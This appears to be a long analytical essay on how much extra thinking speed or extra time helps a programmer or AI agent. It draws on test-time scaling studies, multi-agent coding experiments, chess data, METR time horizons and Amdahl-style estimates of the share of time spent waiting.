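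One long attempt usually does better than many short ones. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) tested five open models on three sets of difficult reasoning problems. With the same number of tokens, attempts that built on earlier ones beat independent attempts in 95.6% of configurations. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar result for a task with many steps. Taking a majority vote among many short answers made a Gemma 3 model slightly more accurate, but spending about as many tokens on step-by-step reasoning helped far more.

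For some problems, one long chain of reasoning can be worth exponentially many short ones. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues showed this in *Let Me Think!* (2025) for problems about whether a route exists between points in a network. A maze roughly illustrates why. If the way out involves twenty forks with two paths each, someone with time to explore can go back after each dead end, but someone with time for only one walk has to guess right twenty times in a row, and the chance of that is about one in a million. Even if a hundred people each guessed independently, the chance that any of them got out would be only about one in ten thousand.

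The same arithmetic applies to any problem that a short attempt rarely solves. A hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success if each has a 1% chance, but only a 1% chance if each has a 0.01% chance. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the result as a plateau, where repeated attempts have solved the easy problems and each further problem often takes exponentially more computation. Someone also has to recognise the right answer among the attempts.

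*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports a contrasting result, in favor of parallel attempts. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, many parallel attempts were about 22% more accurate than one attempt in which the model was repeatedly prompted to think more, and about 47% more accurate than one in which it had to use an exact number of tokens. Both single-attempt methods forced the model to think longer than it otherwise would have, which sometimes made its answers worse. Sharma and Chopra's models instead used the extra tokens to improve on earlier attempts. So a longer line of thought seems to be better only when the thinker has a good use for the extra time.

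### Teams of agents

Agents working on the same program lose output much as people do. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents coding jobs of twenty parts each. In the most divisible version, eighteen parts were independent of one another, and in the least divisible, sixteen depended on each other. The researchers told each agent in advance which parts to do, to keep coordination losses as low as possible.

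The typical speed-up on the most divisible jobs was about 2.2 times, while Amdahl's formula would allow a team of five up to 3.6 times. This shortfall came mainly from two of the three models. Teams of the third, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not fall significantly below Amdahl's limit. On the least divisible jobs, extra agents gave almost no speed-up.

Several agents can even take longer together than one would alone. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to two kinds of extra work. Each new agent has to work out things that the agent handing out the work already knew, and someone has to reconcile the results afterwards. Suppose a job has four parts of ten minutes each. One agent needs forty minutes. Four agents working at the same time need ten minutes for the parts, but if they also spend fifteen minutes working out the background and twenty reconciling the results, they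 take forty-five.

The best-documented large project of this kind is a C compiler that agents wrote in early 2026. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a processor can follow. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. He set sixteen agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, to write the compiler from scratch. They worked for two weeks at a cost of just under $20,000 and wrote 100,000 lines of code. The compiler can build a working version of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three types of processor.

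The agents had no manager and couldn't send one another messages. An agent claimed a task by creating a text file, and if two tried to claim the same task, the system that stored their code forced the second to choose another. Every session began without memory of the project, so the agents spent a lot of time reading notes from earlier sessions. They also often rewrote functions that already existed, so Carlini eventually gave one agent the job of merging the duplicates.

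At first the compiler failed many separate tests, so each agent could work on a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was a single task. All sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. During this time, sixteen agents were no better than one, so λ was effectively zero. A single agent running sixteen times as fast would have fixed that bug, and then the next, in a sixteenth of the time.

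Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, a long-established compiler, to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random. The new compiler handled the rest. If the kernel failed to run, the fault was in the files the new compiler had handled, and further rounds could narrow it down. Different agents could then fix different bugs in different files. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled certain pairs of files together, and finding those took another technique.

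So Carlini turned a serial job into a parallel one, but he needed a finished compiler to do it. Programmers building something new would have no finished version to compare their work with. The agents' compiler also had serious limitations. It relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Near the end, new features often broke old ones. Even so, Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created several well-known compilers and programming languages, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

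Carlini's sixteen agents worked for two weeks, or thirty-two agent-weeks in total, but the project may not have made as much progress as one agent would have made in thirty-two weeks. He didn't run a single agent for that long, so nobody can calculate λ from his results.

### Whether copies would coordinate better than people

Most of the evidence about λ comes from people, and copies of an AI might lose less by dividing their work. Trammell points out that new copies can start with the same training and project information, and can share code and records without years of education. He thinks replacing human researchers with AI could produce a large one-time improvement in how well researchers work in parallel. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) adds that copies could exchange information so quickly that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee,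 and the organisation would need fewer layers of management.

There is already some evidence for this. Lin and colleagues started each agent from a copy of a planning agent's conversation, so it already had the planner's decisions. The planner also wrote down shared conventions before the others began, and it divided the work only when it predicted a worthwhile saving. Across nine tasks, this system was on average 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code, Anthropic's standard coding agent. Carlini's agents had none of these advantages, so a better-organised team might well have lost less time.

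Starting from the same point helps the copies less as the work goes on, because each copy learns things that the others don't know. If a hundred copies each write 10,000 tokens of code and notes, every copy would have to read 990,000 tokens to catch up with the rest. Summaries would reduce the reading, but they can leave out details that another copy later needs. However well the copies communicate, they can't begin a step until they have the result it depends on.

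Copies of the same model can get through more work together, but it is also unclear how much else they gain from one another. Human groups benefit from their members' different specialities, and Genewein and colleagues call it an open research question whether groups of near-identical AIs can benefit in a similar way. They also note that running more copies of a model doesn't make any one of them more intelligent. Running one copy faster doesn't either, so even the best form of extra capacity is of limited help with a problem that is too hard for the programmer.

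## What extra time gives a mind of fixed ability

A programmer who can't solve a problem in a year might solve it in two, or might never solve it. The example gives the programmer more time but the same ability, so it works only for projects where time is what the programmer lacks. Vinge's sped-up dog is the extreme case, because even a thousand years of a dog's life might not produce any human insight.

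### The fast dog and the poodles

Four years after Vinge's essay, Bostrom (1997) argued in *Genius dogs*, a message to an internet mailing list, that dogs could indeed perform at the level of a genius. His argument relies on the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads one symbol at a time from a long tape, looks up what to do in a fixed table of rules, writes a symbol and moves along. A patient person can follow the same rules by hand on scrap paper. According to Church's thesis, which most computer scientists accept, a Turing machine with enough tape and time can compute anything that any mechanical process can. Bostrom took this to include whatever a superintelligent mind does, so a person who worked fast enough could run the superintelligence's program on paper.

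Bostrom describes how simulated poodles could run a general learning algorithm or a simulation of a human genius. Twenty poodles first spend a few months learning to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, which is enough to perform a computing machine's basic operations. An enormous computer then simulates their brains, with the instructions written on a simulated tape so that no dog has to remember them. Bored dogs make mistakes, but the twenty won't all start to get bored at the same moment, so the majority's answer counts. Any dog that disagrees gets a simulated electric shock.

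Within an hour, Hal Finney, another member of the list, objected in *Re: Genius dogs* (1997) that Bostrom had assumed the superintelligent program already existed, in which case it would run much better on a computer than on a pack of dogs. Finney thought the interesting question was how hard such a program would be to create. He added that the intelligence would belong to the simulated mind, not the dogs. Bostrom agreed the next day that only the whole system would be superintelligent and that his message had been rather silly.

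Finney thought an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long or hard they thought. He suggested giving an average person unlimited time on the hardest problems from the Mensa tests, though he worried about cheating. Nobody on the list seems to have tried this experiment.

The poodle argument shows that a slow mind can execute a clever program that someone else supplies. In the programmer example, the mind has to find the program itself. It could in principle try every possible program in turn, but speed hardly helps, because each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to try. In the same time, a mind working a hundred times faster could search programs less than seven bits longer, which is about one character of text.

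Bostrom then made a different claim, about a person of normal intelligence who knows the basics of programming and has an arbitrarily powerful computer with cameras and robot arms. He thought it might be possible to teach this person, in less than a week, to program a superintelligence, because the necessary algorithm might be very simple. For example, with enough computing power, one could simulate the evolution of life on Earth and wait for intelligence to appear.

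Finney had asked the list a similar question a year earlier, about a computer that finishes any program instantly, and most who replied thought a few days' work might be enough. He was more sceptical, and asked which program they would write first, what they expected to learn from it and what they would do next. Someone could start with Tierra, a program in which small pieces of code compete and reproduce, and let it run until large organisms appeared. But the result would probably be a mess that took years to understand, and it might contain intelligent beings that the programmer couldn't recognise.

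Even if Bostrom was right, his claim would not help the programmer in the example much. The person in his version has unlimited computing power and a teacher who already knows the algorithm. Bostrom expected the algorithm to be too inefficient for practical use. A process that took four billion years would still take forty million at a hundred times the speed. His guess that simple learning rules could achieve a lot has looked better since language models appeared, but it took a large research community decades to find rules that worked and the hardware to run them.

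### Speed and universality

A fast programmer might succeed where a fast dog would fail, because programmers can do many things that dogs can't. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) tries to identify the ability that makes the difference. He uses "universality" to mean a hypothetical level of learning ability at which a mind could keep improving itself without limit. This requires much more than the ability to carry out a Turing machine's steps, which even dogs have.

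Hall distinguishes universality from speed. He predicted that, ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run a thousand times faster on hardware of the same price and produce a person's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks. The faster machine would still have the same limits on what it can learn, though Hall admits that it's difficult to think of it as no more powerful than a person. Chimpanzees learn many things, but Hall says they will never build even a chimp-level AI, no matter how long they work on it.

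It is less clear whether people are universal. Hall notes that many people feel they could learn anything given enough time, but that plenty of them reach a point in mathematics, programming or music where they stop making progress. He finds the history of science more convincing, because the scientific community seems able to learn without limit in the long run. But this is evidence about a community, and he suggests that an average individual may be just below the universal level. He wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would simply get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself faster and faster.

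The IQ figures are guesses, but Hall's contrast applies directly to the programmer. If project X is to rewrite ten million lines of old code in a newer language, a hundred years may well be enough, because a competent programmer knows how to do each part. But if X is to find a method that nobody has thought of, the programmer may work competently for a hundred years without finding it.

One reason is that people tend to keep their assumptions. Hall asks whether a single person, even one with no limits on memory or lifespan, might become too set in their ways to keep making progress. In science, someone else with different assumptions can propose a new theory, as Alfred Wegener did with continental drift. A programmer working alone for a hundred years has no one else to do this, and after wrongly ruling out the right design in the third year, could spend the remaining ninety-seven improving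 the wrong one.

### A century of one person's work

An estimate of a hundred years' output depends heavily on how one extrapolates from a shorter period. Suppose a programmer's annual output grows by 10% a year for the first ten years, as skill improves, and then stays level. Over a hundred years, the total is about 228 times the first year's output. If the 10% growth continued for the whole century, the total would be about 138,000 times the first year's. Someone who had observed only the first ten years couldn't tell these two cases apart.

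The first case is much more plausible. Hall says it takes about a decade to become really expert in a field, and a programmer who has already mastered the relevant tools has less left to gain from practice. Some of the skill also loses its value as the work changes. For example, ten years spent learning the details of one database won't help much once the project has replaced that database.

For an ordinary person, knowledge also goes out of date because other people keep inventing things. A programmer who had somehow worked from 1926 to 2026 would have started before electronic computers existed and finished with the internet, both invented by other people. The sped-up programmer gets a hundred subjective years of work but only one year of other people's inventions. The field would barely change in that time, so it is misleading to picture the programmer keeping up with a century of progress.

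The fast programmer would also have to work almost alone, because colleagues' replies would seem to take months. Without criticism, a mistaken assumption can last much longer, and the programmer can't rely on someone else to suggest an idea they've missed.

A sped-up person might not stay sane. Bostrom guessed that someone sped up a million times would go mad within a second, or about twelve subjective days, because they would lack normal sensory input. Vinge thought a mind that stayed at the same capacity would look like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. These problems make it harder to use a real person as the model for a century of work, though a century is well short of Vinge's few thousand years, and a machine need not suffer from isolation or boredom as people do.

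### What chess players gain from more time

No study can follow one programmer for a hundred years, but chess provides good evidence over shorter periods. Tournaments limit how long players can think, and chess programs, which are much stronger than any human, can grade every move.

*Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) compared slow and fast games that 20 grandmasters played at Wijk aan Zee, in the Netherlands, in 1998 and 1999. The games formed 104 pairs, each with one slow and one fast game between the same two opponents. Players had an average of three minutes a move in the slow games and 7.5 seconds, a twenty-fourth of the time, in the fast ones. In the fast games, the share of moves that a chess program classed as mistakes rose from 20% to 27%, and the average mistake grew from about one pawn's worth of advantage to about one and a half.

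With the two measures combined, the average loss per move nearly doubled when players had less time, from 0.20 to 0.38 pawns, and 18 of the 20 players did worse. The difference was 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large by the standards of psychology. Even so, 24 times as much thinking time only roughly halved the loss. The players were already so good that most of their moves needed little extra time.

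Psychologists disagree about whether losses like this are large. An earlier study by Chabris and Hearst found that top grandmasters made 5.02 serious blunders per thousand moves in slow games and 6.85 in games with about a sixth of the time. Gobet argues in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that this increase is small for such a large cut in time. He would expect a larger one if grandmasters mainly calculated ahead. He thinks they depend mostly on recognising patterns learned over years, which lets them find good moves without searching very far.

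Gobet also recalls a finding by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who compared the world champion Max Euwe with a strong amateur. Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than the amateur did after fifteen minutes. The amateur had 180 times as long, so even if he had thought a hundred times faster than Euwe, he would still have understood less in the same five seconds. De Groot was describing what players noticed in particular positions, so his finding doesn't establish how much extra speed would make up for a difference in ability in general. But it does show that thinking a hundred times faster can be too little to close the gap between two people who are both good at the same thing.

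*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) studied a large set of three-minute games from an internet chess server. It found that a small increase in a position's difficulty affected the blunder rate more than a large increase in the time available. Extra time also helped stronger players more, relative to their usual error rate. Anyone who imagines a brilliant colleague with more time may therefore overestimate how much the same time would help an average one.

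### Drawing a curve of results against time

A forecaster can look for the point where extra time stops helping by giving a worker the same kind of task under several time limits and measuring how much each doubling of time improves performance. If each doubling adds less than the last, performance is leveling off.

*A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (Regan, 2025) gives three data points for chess, measured on the rating scale, where 1600 is a good club player, 2200 a master and 2800 a contender for the world championship. The times are per player, for the first sixty moves.

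| Time per player | Quality of play compared with 150 minutes | Gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 575 points lower | |
| 25 minutes | 240 points lower | 144 points |
| 150 minutes | the same | 93 points |

Going from 5 minutes to 25 is about 2.3 doublings and adds 335 points, or 144 for each doubling. Going from 25 minutes to 150 is about 2.6 doublings and adds 240, or 93 for each. The curve clearly flattens, given Regan's margin of error of about 25 points.

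With a hundred times the standard time, or 250 hours a game, the player would gain about 620 points if every further doubling added 93, enough to turn a master into a contender for the world championship. But if the gain per doubling kept shrinking at the same rate, it would reach zero at about nine times the standard time, or 22 hours, after adding only about 100 points. Both curves fit the last two measurements, and the one that levels off fits all three. The data don't show which would be right at 250 hours, and stretching one afternoon into a century would take a factor far larger than a hundred.

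The experimenter has to set the time limits, because if the workers choose how long to spend, more time can go with worse results. In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) examined more than 215,000 moves by professional chess players. In slow games, each extra minute spent on a move went with about a 1.8 percentage point lower chance of finding the best move, but an extra hour left on the clock went with about a five point higher chance. Both figures control for how hard the position was for a computer.

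This is probably because players think longest when they are confused. Regan found an extreme case among players rated 2000 to 2200, who played at a level of about 2860 on moves that took them at most thirty seconds and about 1460 on moves that took five to ten minutes. The quick moves were mostly easy, so the difference doesn't show that these players would play better if they moved faster.

### AI systems with longer budgets

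People can do better than machines at one time limit and worse at another, so a comparison at a single limit can be misleading. The best-known example is *RE-Bench* (Wijk and colleagues, 2024), from METR, which measures what AI systems can do. It gave AI agents and human experts the same seven research-engineering tasks in machine learning, such as making a program run faster or training a better model.

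With two hours in total for each task, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, people were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, they scored twice as high as the best agent. Both people and agents divided the 32 hours among separate attempts. The agents wrote and tested code quickly, but people gained more from additional time. Four times as long was enough to put people ahead, though a forecaster who had seen only the two-hour result might have expected a hundred times as long to extend the agents' lead.

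The agents in that comparison are now two years old, and METR has since recorded much longer time horizons on a set of tasks that includes these seven, so the eight-hour crossing point describes only the agents of 2024. Newer agents still need to be compared at several time limits. *Does Thinking More always Help?* found that some models do worse when forced to reason past the point where they would have stopped, so a machine's performance can even fall with more time.

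Even a large budget can leave most open problems in mathematics unsolved. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős runs in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 open problems on a fixed budget, and reportedly 5 across all attempts, leaving 63 unsolved. Solving any of them is impressive, since no mathematician had. But we can't tell from two totals where the gains from a larger budget level off, and the extra successes may have come from more tries instead of longer ones. Testing the same problems at ten and a hundred times the budget would show more about the effect of extra time.

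### Time horizons and half-lives

METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete, based on how long they take people, rather than how long the AI can work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes how researchers estimate the time skilled people need for each of many tasks, then fit a curve to the agent's success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%. An agent with a four-hour horizon may take ten minutes to finish a task that takes a person four hours, and giving it four hours might not help at all.

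In METR's 2025 measurements, the horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter than at 50%. An agent that succeeded at half of the tasks that took people an hour would therefore succeed at 80% only when the tasks took people ten to fifteen minutes. METR had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with confidence. Projects lasting years also usually involve a lot of unclear feedback and searching for information that nobody has provided. When METR's researchers read through failed attempts, they noticed that agents struggled in both situations.

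By May 2026, METR's best estimate of the time horizon for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of those tasks are long enough to show where the success rate falls to half.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the shape of these curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If a task consists of many steps, and each step has the same small chance of ruining the attempt, the success rate falls by half each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. This is how radioactive atoms decay, except that the clock measures how long a person would need for the task. For a task of length t and a half-life of h,

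success rate = 2^(−t/h)

The half-life is the same as the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times as long. A 99% success rate would require tasks about one-seventieth as long as the 50% horizon.

METR's measured gap of four to six times is wider than Ord's formula predicts. Later analyses fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull curve, which one can write as

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

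This is Ord's formula when κ is 1. With a κ below 1, the chance of failure in each further hour falls as the task goes on. An 80% horizon four to six times shorter than the 50% one implies a κ of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Hamilton's analysis found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. It also quotes Ord's conclusion in 2026 that agents probably don't have a constant half-life after all.

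An agent's failure rate can fall over time even when its work gets no easier, so a falling rate doesn't necessarily mean that a sped-up programmer who got through the first few hours could expect an easier time afterwards. Suppose an agent always succeeds at half of the tasks, and on the other half has a 50% chance of failing in every hour. It succeeds at 75% of one-hour tasks, 62.5% of two-hour tasks and about 56% of three-hour tasks. Among attempts that haven't yet failed, the failure rate drops from a quarter in the first hour to a sixth in the second and a tenth in the third, even though it stays at 50% on the hard tasks.

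*Within-task hazards of AI agents* makes the general version of this argument. A time-horizon curve compares different tasks, so it can't distinguish a change in the agent's reliability during a task from differences between the tasks. Ord had already mentioned the possibility in a footnote. Running the agent many times on the same task can separate the two, because the task's difficulty stays fixed.

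The distinction matters a great deal for long projects. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, meaning it has an even chance of completing a 16-hour task, whichever curve is used. On a task that needs a full working year, or 2,000 hours, its chance of success is effectively zero with a constant half-life, about one in 700 million with a κ of 0.7, and about one in 60 with Hamilton's value for people.

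None of these figures is a sensible forecast, because people who complete year-long projects make mistakes along the way. They test their work, find the faults and fix them. The formula leaves most of that out because it assumes that one bad step ends the attempt, and an agent that could repair its own errors might do much better than the formula predicts. The programmer's century of 200,000 working hours is also 12,500 times as long as the longest tasks for which METR considers its measurements reliable.

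## What the programmer would finish in a year

A programmer who thinks a hundred times faster still has to wait for other people and machines. In *Prototyping A Process Monitoring Experiment*, Bradac, Perry and Votta describe an imaginary developer who takes ten working days to write one component of a large system. After two days he needs a description of some hardware, but the librarian who keeps it is away at a class, so he loses the third day. The document arrives the next morning, and by late afternoon he has found that it contradicts his notes. The hardware designer offers to help, but she has to get the circuit diagrams from the same library, which delays him two more days. He then finishes the component in four days.

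He works on seven of the ten days and waits for the librarian on the other three. At a hundred times the speed, he would do the seven days' work in about half an hour, but he would still wait three days for the librarian. The component would take 3.07 days instead of ten, so he would finish it only 3.3 times as fast.

The unaccelerated share, f, is the fraction of a job's original time spent on things that stay at ordinary speed. Here it is 30%. If a job originally takes time T, the unaccelerated part still takes fT, and the rest takes (1 − f)T/s, where s is the speed-up factor for thinking alone. Dividing T by the total gives Amdahl's formula, with one faster worker in place of many workers:

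overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f)/s)

The overall speed-up can't exceed 1/f, however large s becomes. If f is 10%, even an infinitely fast programmer would finish only ten times sooner.

Several kinds of delay count towards f. The programmer has to wait while computers compile the program and run its tests. Some faults also take a long time to appear. *More Than a Gigabuck* (Wheeler, 2001) mentions a ten-month trial in which Windows NT servers crashed about every six weeks. Someone looking for the cause with a single server would wait about six weeks for each new crash. Users need time to try a new version and notice its problems, and colleagues have their own work to do.

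The table shows the formula's results for a programmer who thinks a hundred times faster and runs all year. With no waiting, the total is the 438 working years calculated earlier.

| Unaccelerated share | Overall speed-up | Working years, if waits continue day and night | Working years, if every wait is for someone in office hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 438 | 438 |
| 1% | 50 | 220 | 50 to 100 |
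| 10% | 9.2 | 40 | 9 to 10 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 14 | 3.3 |

The last column is lower because running all night doesn't make a colleague's working day any longer. With an f of 10%, each working year of 2,000 hours includes 200 hours of waiting. If all of that waiting is for people who also work 2,000 hours a year, only ten working years' worth of it fits in a calendar year. The programmer can think at night, but then has to wait for the office to open. Most projects involve both kinds of waiting, so their totals would fall between the two columns.

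If the waits continue day and night, the programmer can do the original example's hundred years of work in one year only if f is below about 3.4%. If every wait is for people who work office hours, f can be at most 1%, and at 1% the programmer would need to have a question ready at every moment of the working day.

### How much of a programmer's time is waiting

Time-use studies of programmers don't measure f directly. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers about their previous working week. They spent about 12% of their time on meetings and communication, 11% on coding new features, 9% on debugging, 6% on design and 5% on reviewing code. None of the survey's sixteen categories was waiting.

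Other estimates of meeting time vary. *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021) puts meetings at 15% of a typical day before the pandemic, based on earlier research, and at 8% to 10% for developers working from home. In *Understanding coordination in global software engineering* (2020), developers spent about two hours a day in meetings and unplanned conversations, or a quarter of an eight-hour day. If only meetings stayed at ordinary speed, the overall speed-up would be between 4 and 11 times, based on these figures.

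But time spent in meetings is a poor estimate of f. A programmer working alone would need fewer meetings, which would lower f. However, a developer who answers email during a slow test will probably report the time as email, so the wait isn't recorded. Time reported as testing is also a poor estimate, because it combines thinking about what to test with watching the tests run.

In *People, Organizations, and Process Improvement*, Perry, Staudenmayer and Votta (1994) had 13 developers at AT&T record their time every day for a year. The developers were actively working on a given project for only 40% of the time it took. If the other 60% took as long as before, a programmer who thought a hundred times faster would finish the project only 1.7 times as fast.

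That is too pessimistic, because the developers spent most of the other 60% on different projects. Most had two projects at once, which Perry and colleagues believe is how organisations cope with people getting stuck. A programmer with one project would avoid the interruptions but have nothing else to do while waiting.

Humphrey, a specialist in how software teams work, gave an even lower figure in an interview with InformIT, saying that engineers typically spend between three and twelve hours of a forty-hour week on project tasks. If only those tasks were sped up, the overall speed-up would be at most 1.4. Much of the remaining time probably goes to company business that a programmer hired only for project X could skip.

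The share also changes during a project. Perry and colleagues found that coding often involved the least waiting, probably because it depends less on outside experts and resources. *Waiting in software projects* re-analyses a 30-month diary that Bradac and colleagues reconstructed for one lead engineer, and concludes that a developer waits more near the beginning. Measuring f only during coding would therefore underestimate it for the whole project, which includes deciding what to build.

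An f of 10% to 30% therefore seems reasonable for a programmer in an ordinary organisation, though none of these studies establishes it. An f of 1% would require an unusually self-contained project.

### What that many working years have produced

A Linux distribution combines the Linux kernel with thousands of other programs, such as compilers, databases and web browsers. Wheeler counted just over 30 million lines of code in Red Hat Linux 7.1, released in 2001, and estimated that a company would have needed about 8,000 person-years to write it. At that rate, the sped-up programmer would take 18 years even if it never waited, and about 200 years with an f of 10%.

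The same figures imply an average of about 3,750 lines per person-year, so one can compare a year's output with individual programs in the distribution.

| Working years | Lines of code | Program for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 438 | 1,640,000 | The X Window System, which handles graphics (1,840,000) |
| 220 | 825,000 | The GCC compilers (984,000) |
| 40 | 150,000 | Linuxconf, a configuration tool (159,000) |
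| 14 | 53,000 | A quarter of the Python programming language (201,000) |

These comparisons are rough. Wheeler applied COCOMO, the predecessor of the cost model described earlier, to the number of lines in each program, and had no records of anyone's hours. Under COCOMO, effort rises slightly faster than size, so the largest programs would need more time than the average suggests. The number of lines is also a poor measure of quality, and a programmer with time to spare might write a shorter program that does the same job.

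The kernel is a useful test case because project X was a new operating system. The kernel had 2.4 million lines, or about 650 working years at the average rate, so the programmer couldn't finish it in a year even without waiting. However, 57% of those lines were in drivers, the code that operates particular devices such as printers and network cards. The remaining million lines would take about 280 working years. The programmer could write them in a year if f were close to zero, but not if it were 1%. Leaving out the drivers would also avoid a lot of waiting, since a driver needs testing on the actual device.

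The minimum size of an operating system that people would accept as a replacement keeps growing. Wheeler estimated that developing all of Red Hat Linux 7.1 would cost a little over $1 billion in 2000 prices. The Linux Foundation later updated the estimate using Fedora 9, another Linux distribution, and put the cost of developing its kernel alone at $1.4 billion.

Programs written by one person or a few people are closer to the thought experiment. Donald Knuth began the typesetting program TeX in 1977 and was still making substantial changes in 1989. Richard Hipp released the database program SQLite in 2000, and he and a small team have developed it ever since. Terry Davis spent about a decade working almost alone on TempleOS, an operating system with its own programming language but no networking. These are calendar years, and Knuth was also a professor and wrote other software while he worked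 on TeX. So even 14 working years might be enough for a program like TeX or TempleOS, if the programmer were as talented as Knuth or Davis.

Those projects also benefited from many years of other people's experience. Knuth paid people who reported errors in TeX, and their reports came in for more than a decade. The fast programmer might write as much code as he did, but would have only one year of error reports to learn from.

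A team's person-years and one mind's working years aren't interchangeable either. Wheeler's figure includes management, which one programmer doesn't need. Teams also lose output by dividing the work, so at a parallelisation exponent of 0.7, one mind could do in 25 working years what a hundred people do in one.

This doesn't mean one mind could write the distribution in a quarter of Wheeler's 8,000 years. Wheeler estimated each component separately because different groups had developed most of them independently, and dividing work that is already separate loses little. The groups also knew things that one programmer would have to learn. LAPACK, for example, is a numerical linear algebra library of nearly half a million lines, and a good programmer could easily know nothing about the subject.

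### Whether the waiting can shrink

The table bases f on how people work now, but a programmer who thought a hundred times faster would have good reasons to work differently. Suppose a test takes ten minutes. A person might as well run it. The fast programmer could do nearly 17 hours of thinking in that time, so it could be worth spending two working days' worth of thought on the code to avoid a single test.

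Suppose a forty-hour job includes forty of these tests, which take 6 hours and 40 minutes in total. The fast programmer needs only 20 minutes to think but has to wait for all the tests, so the job takes seven hours, which is 5.7 times as fast as a person. If thinking twice as long made half of the tests unnecessary, the job would take four hours, which is 10 times as fast. A person who worked this way would take 70 hours instead of 40.

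The programmer could also run tests in parallel. If a server crashes about every six weeks, 42 identical servers should produce about one crash a day between them. This works if the crashes are random. If the cause builds up slowly, such as a log file filling a disk, all 42 will run for six weeks and then crash together.

Simulators can replace some of the slow equipment. The developers in Perry and colleagues' study booked their test laboratory in blocks of four or eight hours. In four hours, the fast programmer could put ten weeks' work into a simulator of the laboratory's equipment and then use it as often as necessary. But a simulator only includes what its author knows about. The developer in the ten-day example had a two-year-old hardware document that contradicted his notes. If he had built a simulator from that document, he might have tested his component against the wrong hardware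 and found no faults.

The programmer could also use the waits to work on something else. A forty-hour job with an f of 10% takes the fast programmer 4.36 hours, but only 0.36 of those are spent thinking, so the programmer could alternate between about twelve such jobs and hardly ever be idle. If the waits for different jobs can overlap, this would bring the year's total close to 438 working years again. No single job would finish any sooner, so this helps only if project X has a dozen parts that can go ahead separately.

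John Gustafson similarly observed in 1988 that people often use a faster computer to solve a larger problem in the same time, rather than the old problem in less time. If the fast programmer took on enough extra work that waiting filled only 10% of the *new* schedule, the output would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 100, or about 90 times a person's. In Amdahl's formula the 10% is a share of the original schedule, so the output is only 9.2 times a person's. Someone who finds that a fast agent spends 10% of its day waiting should therefore not use that figure as f.

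### Learning from a world that has not sped up

Even a programmer who is never idle may run short of information. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers an agent interacting with an environment. If both speed up equally, their interaction stays the same, and only an outside clock could show the difference. If only the agent speeds up, it can think more about each observation, but from its own point of view observations arrive less often. Hutter expects its decisions to improve, though he suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited information.

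Suppose users send the programmer 500 reports a year. A programmer who does 438 working years of thinking in that time gets little more than one report per working year of thinking, instead of 500. The programmer could spend the night before a colleague answers a question considering every possible answer in detail, but would still not know which one the colleague will give.

Hutter's argument is about relative speed, so it also shows which waits are easiest to remove. A company could buy faster computers, or more of them, to run compilers and automatic tests. This would in effect speed up part of the programmer's environment, but the company can't speed up its customers in the same way.

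Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, goes further, arguing that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that practice requires problems that come only from the real world, at its own pace. AI companies have plenty of text describing how to negotiate or run a business, but few records of people actually doing it. Learning more from each example wouldn't help where there are no examples. So Reed expects that AI systems could automate AI research and still not become superhuman at most other work until companies had used them widely.

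Reed doubts that a fast mind could simulate the practice it needs, for two reasons. First, a system can't tell whether it is improving at something unless it has a reliable way to judge success. He says that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems used to test AI. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Second, some information doesn't exist yet. What customers will pay for depends on choices they haven't made, so a simulator can't copy those choices.

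Reed compares this to *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He plays rarely and spends weeks preparing strategies, which usually turn out to be useless within about five minutes. The example shows how preparation can fail, but that may be because his opponents are better at the game, and a stronger player's preparation might work.

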